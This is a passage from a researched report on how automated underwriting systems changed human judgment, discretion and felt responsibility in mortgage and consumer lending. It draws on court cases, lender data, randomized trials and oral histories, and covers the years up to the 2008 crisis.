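- It included discretion and independent judgment on matters of significance.

Lenders therefore had a financial reason to say that underwriters exercised judgment, and underwriters had a financial reason to say that they only applied rules. Undisputed facts, such as how managers measured performance, are more reliable than either side's general description of the job.

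Andrew Whalen, an underwriter at J.P. Morgan Chase for four years, assessed applications using the bank's detailed Credit Guide. Some underwriters could make exceptions, although he and the bank disagreed about how often they did. Whalen won his appeal in *Whalen v. J.P. Morgan Chase & Co* (2009, usually cited as *Davis v. J.P. Morgan Chase*) before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The judges decided that underwriters produced loans, the bank's basic service, and were "trained only to apply the credit policy as they found it". Chase evaluated them by their "average of total actions per day" and by whether their decisions followed the guide, not by whether borrowers repaid.

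The judges reached this conclusion without discussing automated underwriting. A thick rulebook and a daily count of decisions were enough to make underwriting look like production work, so software was not the only thing that narrowed the job. Chase asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, with support from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2010), which represents employers, but the Court declined in May 2010.

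Software had a larger role in the Sixth Circuit's *Lutz v. Huntington Bancshares, Inc* (2016), decided by the appeals court that covers Ohio. Huntington's system recommended approving or denying each loan, and the judges wrote that underwriters "essentially review that recommendation". The bank's guidelines ran to thousands of pages. Even so, two of the three judges found that underwriters used discretion, because they could depart from a simple approval or denial in several ways:

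- They could add conditions of their own before approving a loan.
- They could approve a borrower who failed the guidelines but had compensating factors, such as a co-signer.
- They could offer the borrower a different loan.
- They could flag an application that met the guidelines but seemed suspicious or bad for the customer.

As an example of a flagged loan, the judges imagined an elderly customer who wanted to exchange a two-year mortgage for a 30-year one. The underwriter would make sure that the customer understood the request before approving it. The lower court had also reasoned that if the bank needed people as well as software, their decisions must be "more than just mechanical calculations". This argument is weak because a bank might also employ people for mechanical work such as checking pay stubs. The underwriters could commit the bank by approving loans of $250,000 to $1 million,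 which is better evidence that their decisions mattered.

Judge Helene White dissented, calling underwriters "links in a chain" and arguing that other staff had already made the decisions about risk. A bank executive had testified that underwriters could offer a different loan only if the customer met all of its requirements, so the offer looked like another application of the rules. Two other groups checked the loans after the underwriters cleared them. White also pointed out that Huntington did not track which underwriter had approved a loan that later defaulted, or hold that person accountable. Like Chase, Huntington measured how much work its underwriters completed.

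In *McKeen-Chaplin v. Provident Savings Bank* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, agreed with the Second Circuit and ruled for Gina McKeen-Chaplin and other Provident underwriters. The judges reasoned that Provident's managers and the investors who bought its loans decided how much risk to accept, while underwriters only assessed whether each loan fell within that range. Provident argued that its underwriters did quality control, which can count as administrative work. The judges replied that an assembly-line worker who checks whether a part fits is still a production worker. Provident also had separate quality checks, including one in which other staff re-underwrote 10 percent of the loans after closing.

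| | Chase, 2009 | Huntington, 2016 | Provident, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to the guidelines | Some underwriters could make them | Underwriters could make them | Underwriters had to ask permission |
| What underwriters did, according to the court | Produced loans | Helped run the bank | Produced loans |
| Did they use discretion? | Not decided | Yes | Not decided |
| Exempt from overtime pay? | No | Yes | No |

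The courts disagreed mainly about what a bank produces. The Second and Ninth Circuits saw loans as the product and underwriters as helping to make them. The Sixth Circuit thought the bank's main business was selling loans, and that underwriters supported it by advising on which risks to take. The facts also differed, since Huntington's underwriters could approve exceptions that Provident's underwriters had to request.

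Only the Sixth Circuit ruled on whether underwriters exercised discretion. In the Provident decision, the judges said in a footnote that they did not need to reach that question, because the bank had already failed to meet another condition of the overtime exemption. Faegre Drinker's *Are Underwriters Exempt From Overtime Requirements* (2017), a law firm's summary, nevertheless describes the decision as finding that underwriters had no discretion. The Supreme Court left the courts' disagreement unresolved in 2017.

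### How often lenders depart from the recommendation

Bhutta and colleagues studied national data on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for standard 30-year mortgages. Lenders had run them through DU, LP (by then called Loan Product Advisor) or the Federal Housing Administration's scorecard. The systems did not recommend approval for 6 percent of the applications, while lenders denied 10 percent. Lenders' decisions differed from the systems' recommendations on 9 percent.

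We can use these three figures to estimate how often lenders overruled the systems in each direction. In a typical group of 100 applications, lenders denied four more than the systems did, and the two disagreed on nine. Lenders must therefore have denied about 6.5 that the systems accepted and approved about 2.5 that the systems did not.

| Out of 100 applications | Lender approved | Lender denied | Total |
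|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended approval | 87.5 | 6.5 | 94 |
| System did not | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |

Lenders followed the system on about nine applications in ten, but they were much more likely to override an unfavorable recommendation than a favorable one. They denied about 7 percent of applications with a favorable recommendation and approved roughly 40 percent of those with an unfavorable one. The published figures are rounded, so each number inside the table could be off by almost one, but this doesn't change the overall pattern.

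A disagreement with the software doesn't necessarily mean that an underwriter used personal judgment. Lenders could deny a loan the system had accepted because they could not verify the borrower's income or because the appraisal came in too low. Many lenders also had "overlays", company rules stricter than the system's, and an underwriter who applied one might have had no choice. Bhutta and colleagues also counted a loan as not accepted by the system if it failed the loan program's rules, even if the borrower's credit was good. A lender might approve such a loan and keep it. Underwriters could also use judgment and reach the same decision as the software, which these data would not reveal.

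Among applicants with similar recorded finances, lenders were more likely to deny minority applicants whom the system had accepted and to approve white applicants whom it had not. This pattern resembles the one in the Boston study of 1990, although the unexplained gaps were now only 1 to 2 percentage points.

Bhutta and colleagues found signs that company rules caused at least part of the remaining gap. Among the 100 largest lenders, those they estimated to be strictest with white applicants also tended to have the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, while the least strict had almost none. They think strict lenders had tougher standards for things missing from the data, such as savings, and that minority applicants failed these standards more often. The gap for black applicants was also about 2 percentage points wider at financial technology lenders, which automate more of the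 process, than at other lenders. If biased personal judgment were the main cause, the gap should have been narrower there.

The stricter standards had some value in predicting risk. Among 48 lenders that made government-backed loans, the stricter ones had fewer borrowers who fell 60 days behind in the first year, even after Bhutta and colleagues accounted for credit scores, debts and down payments. In Freddie Mac's test in the 1990s, by contrast, underwriters' opinions added nothing to LP's predictions. But Freddie Mac tested individual underwriters' reviews, while Bhutta and colleagues compared whole companies' standards, so the results don't show that underwriters had become better judges.

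Some of the unexplained denials may have resulted from the work of the people who prepared the files. Lenders often attributed these denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify, especially for Asian and Hispanic applicants. In a separate survey of people who got mortgages, black borrowers were much more likely than similar white borrowers to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork. HUD's researchers had suspected in the 1990s that loan counselors gave white customers more effective help. This remained possible under automated underwriting, because a loan officer could still decide how hard to look for a missing document.

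### Human and automated decisions on car loans

It is hard to tell from mortgage data whether people or software make better decisions, because lenders send different files to each. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) avoided this problem with a randomized experiment in car lending. According to a 2020 version of the study, 140,000 applications were randomly assigned to human or automated underwriting. With that many applications, the two groups should have been almost identical on average, so any sizeable difference in results should have come from the underwriting method.

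The automated loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. The difference in default rates is relative, so if 10 percent of the loans underwritten by people defaulted, about 9.3 percent of the automated ones would. The automated loans also had higher interest rates, which helps explain why the difference in profit was larger than the difference in defaults.

The human underwriters combined their own judgment with the lender's guidelines on how to value factors such as credit score and income when setting a loan's price, as Jansen and colleagues explain in an appendix. The experiment therefore compared an algorithm with people who used a simplified set of rules, much as mortgage underwriters do.

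People and software performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people did much worse, while the software's results changed little. The gap was also larger around underwriting cutoffs where the decision-maker's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. For example, an underwriter under pressure to approve more loans might be tempted to adjust a borderline application so that it passes.

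These findings raise doubts about the usual division of work in mortgages, where software clears the easier files and people judge the harder ones. In the car-loan experiment, people did worst on the harder files. But mortgage underwriters also collect information that the software doesn't have, such as the reason for a missed payment or proof that a bonus will continue. They may therefore still be useful for checking whether the recorded facts are complete, even if a formula is better at weighing them.

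Many car lenders have also kept human underwriters, which Khoei calls an "intriguing puzzle" given the evidence in favor of automation. One possible reason is that models are trained on past loans and may fail when conditions change suddenly. When businesses closed in the spring of 2020, a model could still have rated a restaurant worker as a safe borrower, based on a good credit score and the previous month's steady income. An underwriter who called the restaurant would have learned that it had closed.

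## Why did lending staff come to see an approval as the system's decision?

Lenders still relied on underwriters for final approval, so an accept from Desktop Underwriter (DU) or Loan Prospector (LP) was formally only a recommendation. Yet people who worked in mortgage lending recall colleagues treating it as final. These colleagues may have lost felt responsibility, the sense that a decision and its results are one's own. They may also have lost accountability, which means having to answer to others for a decision regardless of how one feels about it. Most of the evidence concerns how much staff relied on the software and doesn't measure either kind of loss. A person can rely heavily on a tool and still feel responsible for the result, as a doctor might with a blood test.

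### How GE's underwriters came to rely on GENIUS

GE's mortgage insurance business left the best-dated record of growing reliance on automated underwriting. It installed GENIUS, its program for judging risk, in a pilot branch in December 1992 and was using it in 28 branches by June 1993.

To build GENIUS, the developers had an expert underwriter rate sample combinations of facts. For example, she might rate a borrower's assets as good or poor depending on the down payment, the savings left over and where the money came from. For each topic she usually rated only 5 to 10 percent of the possible combinations, and an algorithm used her answers to work out how much weight to give each fact. GENIUS combined its ratings of the borrower and the property into one of four recommendations: approve, minor review, in-depth review or decline.

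GENIUS showed its recommendation on the first screen an underwriter saw, along with the reasons for any unfavorable rating, such as inadequate equity. The underwriter could decide immediately or look further. Staff ran the file again whenever they corrected or added something, so GENIUS assessed each application about 2.5 times on average.

Golibersuch and colleagues, who developed GENIUS, report that many underwriters at first doubted it could understand the subtleties of their work. By their account, underwriters came to rely on it gradually over six to nine months, and relied on it heavily after two years. The developers cite higher productivity and better customer service as signs of the underwriters' confidence, but they don't describe any survey of underwriters. They also had a reason to report success, since GE was about to sell GENIUS to other companies.

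Underwriters had a reason to follow GENIUS even if they did not trust it. Every month, auditors compared the underwriters' decisions with the system's recommendations and sent all branches the agreement rates, which GE also used to identify where staff needed more training. A branch that often disagreed would stand out, even if its underwriters were right. But disagreement could also lead GE to change the software. The monthly reviews collected suggestions, and the developers relaxed the part of GENIUS that compared a house with similar properties after it proved too conservative.

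### What the agreement rate can and cannot measure

In the first month, underwriters agreed with 90 percent of all GENIUS recommendations and 98 percent of its approvals. The overall agreement rate then stayed about the same for two years. Underwriters therefore agreed with the system about as often when they doubted it as when they relied on it heavily.

Underwriters probably agreed with GENIUS so often because it imitated an expert from their own company. An underwriter who ignored the screen and read the whole file would usually have reached the same answer. Suppose GENIUS approves 100 applications. One underwriter studies them all and rejects two. Another rejects two that she happens to notice and approves the other 98 without reading them. Both agree with GENIUS 98 percent of the time, but only the first made all 100 decisions herself. To tell them apart, GE could have asked underwriters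 to record a decision before they saw the recommendation, or planted some wrong recommendations to see who noticed.

The time spent on each file gives a rough idea of how much work underwriters still did. They traditionally took 15 to 45 minutes to analyze a loan, and GE estimated that GENIUS had raised their productivity by 20 percent. If the average had been 30 minutes, that gain would have reduced it to 25, which is still much longer than it takes to copy an answer from a screen. But underwriters could have averaged 25 minutes while spending only a minute or two on each approval and much longer on the difficult files.

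GE also tracked the loans that underwriters approved against GENIUS's recommendation. Their delinquency rate was nearly four times that of the loans GENIUS recommended approving. This is good evidence that GENIUS could rank risk, but an individual underwriter would hardly have noticed the difference. If 2 percent of the recommended loans became delinquent, for example, nearly 8 percent of the loans approved against its advice would too, and more than 92 in 100 of those borrowers would still be paying on time. The comparison also can't show that underwriters chose badly among the loans GENIUS recommended declining, because nobody knows whether the borrowers they turned away would have paid on time.

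### What people in the trade remember

A.W. Pickel, who founded the Midwestern mortgage lender LeaderOne in 1992, gives the most direct testimony that staff stopped feeling responsible. In Duke University's *Interview with A.W. Pickel* (2020), he says that eventually, if DU or LP approved a loan, "people didn't care". He thinks staff grew so used to relying on the systems that they stopped applying common sense, and that this contributed to the financial crisis.

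Pickel also praises the systems for "colorblindness", because they did not consider an applicant's race or sex. This was a serious advantage after the findings about lenders' discretion in Boston. Colorblindness may also have given staff a respectable reason to defer to the software. If bias entered through personal judgment, leaving the decision to a program could seem fairer as well as easier. Pickel does not make this connection, but he recalls that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac promoted DU and LP partly because they wanted to lend to more minority borrowers.

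He was speaking about other people, more than ten years after the crisis, and gives no dates or examples for his remark that people didn't care. His interests could also bias him either way. He sat on Freddie Mac's advisory council for LP, which met in very nice hotels to discuss how well brokers were accepting the system. That connection would probably have made him too kind to the software, so it adds some weight to his criticism. On the other hand, he has worked as an expert witness on mortgage lending, in perhaps 50 to 75 court cases by his own estimate. He also says LeaderOne lost business because it refused to make subprime loans, which gives him reason to remember its competitors as careless.

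At least one of his memories looks exaggerated. He says the systems approved almost everything when they first came out. In Freddie Mac's own test, the 1995 version of LP accepted only 45 percent of the loans, although these were riskier than usual.

Ted Tozer helped start the company that became National City Mortgage, a large Ohio-based lender, and ran the department that sold its loans to investors. In Duke University's *Interview with Ted Tozer* (2021), he recalls that when Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac reviewed a loan in the 1980s, they asked for all the underwriter's notes to learn why the underwriter thought the borrower was a good one. After 1995, he says, underwriting became "data validation", and the answer to that question was "what the black box told you".

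If Tozer is right, underwriters lost some accountability as well as discretion. An underwriter who expected a reviewer to read her notes had to have reasons for approving the loan. After the system returned an accept, she mainly had to show that the data were correct, which she could do without forming an opinion about the borrower.

But Tozer is too generous about the old method. He says experienced underwriters could tell which borrowers would succeed because they had seen how their past approvals turned out. Freddie Mac's tests did not support this. He also blames the crisis mainly on Wall Street, but he has his own record to defend, since his company was one of the country's largest producers of reduced-documentation loans.

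Other people in the trade disclaim responsibility in similar words without mentioning the software. Michael Smith, who ran a mortgage brokerage in Florida, says in Duke University's *Interview with Michael Smith* (2021) that brokers used only "the tools that we were given". He means the loan products that came from Wall Street through the banks.

Smith's sense of responsibility closely followed what he could get into trouble for. Once he held the license for his own business, he says, "it was on me" to make sure the staff behaved properly, because otherwise the firm could lose its right to operate. But when borrowers defaulted, he says, "it really wasn't on us", because the banks had underwritten and funded the loans.

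An anonymous underwriter interviewed in *Q&A with a Loan Underwriter* (Peters, 2009) recalls that underwriters were "screaming" about the loans they had to approve, in contrast to the indifference Pickel describes. Managers told them to approve anything an investor would buy, and warned that another lender would approve the loan if they didn't. The underwriter had also heard many stories of managers at other companies threatening underwriters' jobs. By this account, underwriters still had opinions about borrowers but could no longer act on those opinions.

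The underwriter spoke in 2009, much sooner after the events than Pickel, Tozer or Smith, but had the same motive as Smith to blame people higher up. Both accounts suggest that staff could come to see an approval as somebody else's decision even without an automated system.

### Secret rules and a willing buyer

Staff may have deferred to the systems because they were not allowed to see the rules. An underwriter who disagreed with an accept from DU or LP could not dispute the reasoning behind it.

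GENIUS shows that underwriters could come to rely heavily on a system even when its workings were not secret. Its developers deliberately made it a "glass box", so underwriters could read the reasons for each recommendation and GE's risk managers could inspect the weights behind them. Golibersuch and colleagues believe that this openness made the system more credible.

The difference between GENIUS and Loan Prospector (LP) may have affected whether staff felt they could answer for the result. If GENIUS reported inadequate equity, an underwriter could check the down payment and decide whether the objection was fair. When LP returned an "accept," she could check the data but not how LP had weighed them, so she could hardly defend the reasoning as her own.

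The buyer's role is a stronger explanation. An accept from LP came with Freddie Mac's agreement to buy the loan, and it could also release the lender from some of its contractual promises. National City sold every loan it made, so it mainly needed to know whether an investor would buy a loan. In 1990, an underwriter had to interpret the investor's guidelines to find out, but with LP the lender got the answer directly from the investor's own software.

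GENIUS came with no such promise, because GE was the insurer and kept the risk, about $25,000 for each application. Its underwriters came to rely on the system even though there was no outside buyer. But GE had good reason to keep checking whether the recommendations were right, and it tracked the approved loans over time. A lender that had sold the loan had less reason to check. A willing buyer therefore does more to explain lenders' indifference to loan outcomes than their reliance on software.

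### Less paperwork and commission pay

Automated approvals also let lenders collect fewer documents, and the broker Rocke Andrews taught others to enter no more than LP needed. Someone who knows less about a borrower has less basis for an independent judgment, and might more easily treat the system's assessment as the only one.

The dates fit this explanation poorly. According to Tozer, a New York savings and loan association pioneered mortgages with no proof of income before DU and LP existed. These loans were meant for people with irregular earnings, such as entertainers, and required a large down payment. In about 1992 or 1993, a Minneapolis company began accepting less documentation from borrowers with very good credit. Investors and lenders could therefore reduce documentation requirements without an automated underwriting system.

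With GENIUS, staff came to rely more on the system even though they had to enter more information than before, including extra details about the property. Shorter lists may have weakened some people's sense of responsibility, but Pickel, Tozer, Smith and Peters's underwriter do not make that connection.

Commissions gave loan officers and brokers a more obvious reason not to question an approval. Pickel says that in 2020 a loan officer who found their own customers typically earned between 0.85 and 2 percent of the loan. At 1 percent, the loan officer earned $2,000 on a $200,000 mortgage, but only if the loan closed. Pickel once challenged a Philadelphia broker who collected 4 percent on an average loan of $400,000, telling him that he made $16,000 a loan without taking any of the risk of default.

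But commissions were common long before 1995, so they can't explain the change by themselves. A loan officer in 1990 wanted the couple's loan to close just as much as one in 2000 did, but first needed an underwriter to agree. With automated underwriting, the loan officer could often get a recommendation within minutes and had no financial reason to look for problems the software had missed.

Underwriters felt the same pressure indirectly. Tozer says that when a competitor offered a riskier product, commissioned sales staff would ask their managers why they couldn't offer it too. No manager wanted to be the one who refused. Peters's underwriter remembers the result as an instruction to approve.

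### Trust before proof

Most lending staff started relying on the software before they could have seen evidence, such as Freddie Mac's later tests, that it predicted defaults better than they did. Its better predictions would have been a sensible reason to defer to it, and might also have been one of the reasons staff did.

At GE, reliance on the system grew within six to nine months. Golibersuch and colleagues say that a change in underwriting rules takes many months to affect delinquency rates, and in 1995 they described the loans as only beginning to mature. The comparison between loans on which the system was overruled and loans it had recommended therefore came too late to explain much of the early reliance. Freddie Mac's comparisons of underwriters with its worksheet and with LP appeared in 2000 and 2002, when DU and LP were already in wide use.

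Lenders heard claims that the systems were accurate. Pickel recalls people promoting them as able to determine from a credit history whether someone would make their payments. The underwriters at GE also had evidence without waiting for defaults, because from the first month they could see that GENIUS nearly always approved loans they would have approved themselves.

Staff may have been persuaded most by how often the system agreed with them. Someone who checks a colleague's work 50 times and agrees with 49 of the answers will probably check the next 50 less carefully. The agreement doesn't prove that either of them can predict defaults, since they may share mistaken ideas about risk. But it makes checking feel like a waste of time, which could explain why reliance on the system grew while the agreement rate stayed the same.

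Agreement and monthly audits thus seem to best explain reliance at GE. The more convincing causes of the indifference Pickel describes are that a buyer had already accepted the loan and that pay did not depend on whether the borrower repaid.

### German loan consultants who could not overrule the system

The closest study of how lending staff feel about automated decisions was done at a German bank. For *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) interviewed 39 loan consultants, 14 managers and 11 people from the company that supplied the bank's software, which they call CleverLoan. Before CleverLoan, the consultants did the work of both an American loan officer and an underwriter. They met the customer, assessed the application and decided on the loan and its terms.

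The bank's earlier software made recommendations, which consultants could change or ignore. From 2017, a new version of CleverLoan made the whole decision on loans of up to $100,000, mostly unsecured. Consultants typed in the customer's details and passed on the result, and they could not change it or see how the system had reached it.

Strich and colleagues illustrate the difference with Tim, a customer who wants $80,000 to renovate his house, and Sarah, a consultant who has known him for years. Under the old process, Sarah notices that Tim sometimes overdraws his account and still owes money to another bank, but she trusts him and approves the loan. Under the new process, CleverLoan rejects him within minutes because he has too much debt. Tim offers to pay a higher interest rate, but Sarah has no authority to accept.

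Consultants with lending experience felt demoted. One said, "Now I feel more like a data entry assistant." Some shifted their attention to savings plans and other products they could still recommend on their own judgment. They also insisted they could explain loans better than their new colleagues, many of whom had come from the bank's front desk.

The newcomers liked the system because it gave them a job they could not have done before. When a customer objected to a rejection, they pointed to the screen, a practice Strich and colleagues call "responsibility transfer". One said this avoided a long discussion. Another said that since the system made the decision, "you can't actually make mistakes".

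The contrast suggests that people feel the loss of responsibility only if they had it before. Experienced consultants had gained status from making the decision. Newcomers had never made one, so they lost nothing to the system, and it protected them from angry customers. If the same was true in American mortgage lending, part of the change after 1995 may have come from new staff who had never worked without an automated recommendation. Smith, for example, joined the business in the early 2000s with no lending experience, while Tozer had started in 1985.

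Some experienced consultants regained some control over decisions by entering false data. CleverLoan rejected people who had lived in Germany for only a short time, but it did not necessarily verify the date of arrival. One consultant described changing an applicant's time in Germany from one year to two to turn a rejection into an approval. The supplier could detect such changes and tolerated them to some extent, but it contacted the branch if it found a cluster of them. In these cases, the approval would appear in the bank's records as the system's decision, even though a consultant had chosen the outcome.

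These interviews come from one bank in one year, and the newcomers talked mainly about rejections. A consultant who readily blames the system for refusing a customer might feel differently about an approved borrower who later defaults. The consultants also had no power to overrule CleverLoan, so they were correct to say that the system made the decision. American underwriters usually had that power, at least formally.

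Formal authority may matter little if nobody uses it. In *Crediting Humans*, a study of the people who work with automated systems in consumer lending, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) discuss how a company can add an employee who merely "rubber stamps" the output. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. As Züger and colleagues summarize the European Court of Justice's Schufa ruling, a decision can still count as solely automated if the person involved "draws strongly" on the system's output. They also warn that companies may use such employees to absorb liability without giving them the means to influence the result. Employees who are held accountable for a result they cannot influence have little reason to feel responsible for it.

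### Colombian credit committees that worked harder

The best evidence against the idea that scores make people stop thinking is a randomized trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) describes the trial, which tested how credit scores affected the committees that decided on loans.

Few of the bank's borrowers had reliable accounts, so loan officers collected the evidence themselves. For a small restaurant, an officer might count the tables served at lunch and multiply by the average price of a meal. The officer then presented the application to a committee with the branch manager and one or two specialists. If the committee could not decide, it could send the officer back for more information or pass the application to a regional manager. Committee members' bonuses depended on the number, size and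 performance of the branch's loans, regardless of who had approved them, so members could leave a difficult decision to the regional manager without losing any bonus.

For four months, a research assistant sat with the committees in eight branches and used a random number generator to assign each application to one of three groups:

- The committee decided without a score.
- The committee saw the score before discussing the application.
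- The committee made a provisional decision, then saw the score and made a final one.

A statistical model calculated the score from information the loan officer had already collected, so it contained no new facts about the borrower. Having a score reduced the share of applications that committees left undecided by 4.6 percentage points, from about 11 percent. It also increased the time they spent on each application by 16 percent, to about five and a half minutes. The extra time went mainly to applications that took longer to evaluate anyway.

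In the third group, committees became more decisive before they saw the score.

| | Undecided applications per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No score | 110 |
| Score promised but not yet seen | 71 |
| After seeing the score | 58 |

Three-quarters of the improvement, 39 of the 52 applications, came while the committee had the same information as a committee without a score. Members almost never changed a provisional decision to approve or reject. They were evidently using their own judgment, and they used it more because they expected a score.

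Branches that used scores had fewer defaults and more profitable loans than similar branches outside the trial. The trial may understate the effect of scores on effort and decisions, because by the third month committees were deciding almost as often without a score as with one. Paravisini and Schoar think the committees had learned to estimate the score themselves.

Working harder does not necessarily mean that committee members felt more responsible, however. Paravisini and Schoar could not identify exactly why the score had this effect, and two of the possibilities they mention have opposite implications for responsibility. A score might make it harder for a member to exaggerate a friend's creditworthiness, because colleagues could compare the claim with the number. Members would then have worked harder because they were more accountable. Or the score might encourage a committee to decide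 a difficult case because it could point to the number if the borrower defaulted. The committee would then be making more decisions because it expected less blame, much as British bank managers felt protected when a loan had passed credit scoring.

The committees were also in a different position from underwriters using DU or LP. They received a score for the borrower's risk but no recommendation to approve, and no investor had promised to buy the loan. One member had met the borrower and had to explain the application to colleagues in person. An American underwriter typically opened a file after the system had accepted it, often without having met the borrower. The trial is strong evidence that people can use a statistical prediction without becoming careless, but this result may depend on their still having to make the decision themselves.

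Neither the German interviews nor the Colombian trial directly measured how responsible staff felt for approvals. Strich and colleagues asked consultants how they saw their jobs, while Paravisini and Schoar recorded decisions and how long they took. A more direct test would randomly vary whether underwriters saw a recommendation before deciding, then ask them soon after each approval how far they considered the decision their own. Asking them again after a default would be just as important, since people may claim a successful loan as their own judgment and attribute a failed one to the software. In 2025, Züger and colleagues wrote that empirical knowledge was still lacking about the conditions under which people work alongside automated decision systems.

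## What happened when automated approval reached riskier loans before 2008?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, lenders extended automated approval from prime mortgages to subprime loans and to loans with little or no proof of income. The software still based its recommendations on the figures people typed in, but for many of the new loans nobody checked those figures. Borrowers then defaulted far more often than investors' models had predicted. Researchers and people in the industry disagree about how much automation was to blame, because lenders were also dropping checks, selling most of their loans and basing pay on loan volume.

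### Beyond the loans the systems were designed for

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac moved into weaker credit carefully. HUD describes them as buying mainly the better subprime loans while they gathered data to predict defaults and set prices. According to *FICOs and AUS* (2007), an essay by a mortgage specialist who blogged as Tanta, Desktop Underwriter (DU) and Loan Prospector (LP) had special functions for "A-minus" loans, the grade just below prime. But their developers had not designed them for other subprime loans, loans without proof of income, or "jumbo" loans, which were too large for the two enterprises to buy.

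Large private loan buyers developed their own automated systems for riskier loans. The best known were Countrywide's CLUES and GMAC-RFC's AssetWise. A smaller lender could use either system only if it had an agreement to sell loans to the system's owner, which then expected to buy the loans the system approved.

In December 2003 Countrywide was extending CLUES to every branch, outside loan consultant and call center, according to a press release from MindBox (2003), which supplied the program's decision engine. Countrywide's chairman, Angelo Mozilo, said the system took 15 seconds per loan and saved more than $5 million a year in underwriting costs. Countrywide was processing over 100,000 loans a month, so it saved only about $4 on each. The company probably gained more from the speed, since Mozilo also said a larger share of applications now ended in a loan.

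Other subprime lenders used software that a former NASA engineer had designed in the late 1990s. Lynnley Browning reported on it in the New York Times in March 2007. *Subprime's own HAL 9000* (The Real Deal, 2007), which summarizes that article, says the software assessed borrowers in seconds, without waiting for paper copies of their income statements. It also says that "as much as 40 percent" of subprime loans came from automated underwriting, a figure best read as a rough upper estimate.

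According to figures Poon cites, private companies issued $37 billion of securities backed by subprime mortgages in the first quarter of 2003 and $114 billion in the first quarter of 2006. Conventional loans that met Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidelines fell from 62 percent of new mortgages in 2003 to 35 percent in the first half of 2006.

Some lenders also ran these riskier loans through DU and LP, because almost everyone already had access to them. The investor buying the loan would require an approval from one of the systems and add its own list of extra rules. According to Tanta, the systems were a poor fit for these loans. A 20 percent down payment could make up for other weaknesses on an ordinary loan, but underwriters traditionally considered 20 percent down on a $1 million loan about as risky as 10 percent down on an ordinary one. There was no reason to build that adjustment into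 DU or LP, since the enterprises could not buy such a large loan.

Tanta suspected that some lenders wanted the approval more than the analysis. When she reviewed loans for buyers and flagged a terrible one, the lender would answer, "Yeah, but we got a DU approve on that one." She wrote this in March 2007, long before A.W. Pickel and others gave their oral histories, so it is better evidence than their accounts that lending staff answered criticism of a loan by citing its approval.

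### Brokers and the old credit report

Richard Bitner ran a subprime lender, Kellner Mortgage Investments, for five years. In an article for HousingWire, he says that most subprime lenders had some form of automated underwriting by 2004, and that it solved a problem brokers hated. Before then, a broker might get informal approval for a borrower with a credit score of 590 to borrow the full price of a house. Three weeks later the lender would order its own credit report, find that the score had dropped to 550 and withdraw the offer. Bitner's underwriters turned down 10 to 15 percent of brokers' loans for this reason.

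A broker with direct access to the lender's system could get an approval using a credit report he had ordered himself. The lender's underwriter then printed the same report in the lender's name. The lender no longer checked whether the borrower's score had fallen in the meantime because of a missed payment or new debts.

Most investors accepted a credit report for 60 days, while AssetWise accepted one for 120. Some lenders ordered a new report after 60 days anyway to check for drastic changes. If the score had dropped, they could refuse the loan and lose the broker's trust, or lend to someone who no longer qualified. Bitner concludes that automation "helped lenders close loans that should've been declined". His 10 to 15 percent figure comes from one company, and not all of those borrowers would have defaulted. The time limit was also a business decision, since GMAC-RFC could have kept the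 software and required a fresh report.

Lenders lost another check for reasons unrelated to software. According to Bitner's (2010) testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, lenders needed mortgage insurance to turn loans above 80 percent of a home's value into securities until Standard & Poor's (S&P), which rates securities for investors, ruled that they could use a second mortgage instead. Our couple, who would have needed an insurer's approval to borrow 90 percent in 1990, could now borrow 80 percent on one mortgage and 10 percent on another without an insurer seeing the file.

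### Income that nobody checked

For years, DU and LP had let lenders skip some documents, but the lender decided when. Each system first assessed the whole application using the borrower's stated income. If the file was strong enough, the lender might ask for one pay stub instead of two years of tax forms. Borrowers could not count on being asked for less, so lying about their income was risky.

With a stated-income loan, the borrower asked from the start not to prove their income, and people who could not prove it had the most reason to ask. Tanta points out that DU and LP were designed on the assumption that someone could verify any income entered. A borrower who exaggerated their income could therefore look strong enough to be excused from providing the documents that would have disproved it.

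Suppose our couple applies in 2005 for a mortgage on a house that would cost $1,700 a month. They still earn $4,000 a month and pay $440 on other debts, and the lender's system accepts a debt-to-income ratio (DTI) of up to 45 percent.

| | True income | Inflated income |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income entered | $4,000 | $5,200 |
| Housing costs and other debts | $2,140 | $2,140 |
| DTI | 53.5% | 41.2% |
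| Result | Refer | Accept |
| Most they could spend on housing | $1,360 | $1,900 |

The couple's credit score, down payment and debts are the same in both columns, and the software does the arithmetic correctly each time. Adding $1,200 to their stated income lets them take on a housing payment 40 percent larger. If they took on the full $1,900 payment, their debts would take 58.5 percent of their actual income. Staff could also resubmit a file with new figures, so a dishonest loan officer could keep raising the income until the file passed.

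When Ameriquest, a large subprime lender, automated its loan process, it cut more than half of the 50 steps used to administer a loan, according to Baseline, a business technology magazine. Some of those steps had confirmed facts such as the borrower's salary. Former loan officers said that colleagues took advantage of this to get loans approved for borrowers who did not qualify.

Even when people read the files, they often let implausible incomes through. Investment banks hired contract underwriters to re-examine loans they planned to buy. *Blowing the Whistle on the Mortgage Bubble* (Khan, 2013) includes interviews with several of these underwriters. Chico Morton remembered a waitress who supposedly earned $12,000 a month. His supervisor's response to such cases was "Looks reasonable to me." Eileen Loiacono doubted the file of a man who claimed to make $280,000 a year from a mobile car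 wash. When she asked a representative of the Wall Street buyer about it, he told her they would take the loan because the borrower's credit was good.

These are memorable cases that the underwriters chose to tell years later. Richard Bowen, a chief underwriter at Citigroup, gives a better idea of how common such problems were. His staff sampled prime loans that the bank was buying from other lenders, and 40 to 45 percent of the files lacked critical documents. A file might show a debt-to-income ratio of 40 percent with no proof of the income. About 60 percent of the sample either lacked critical documents or plainly broke the bank's policy.

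### How much did borrowers exaggerate?

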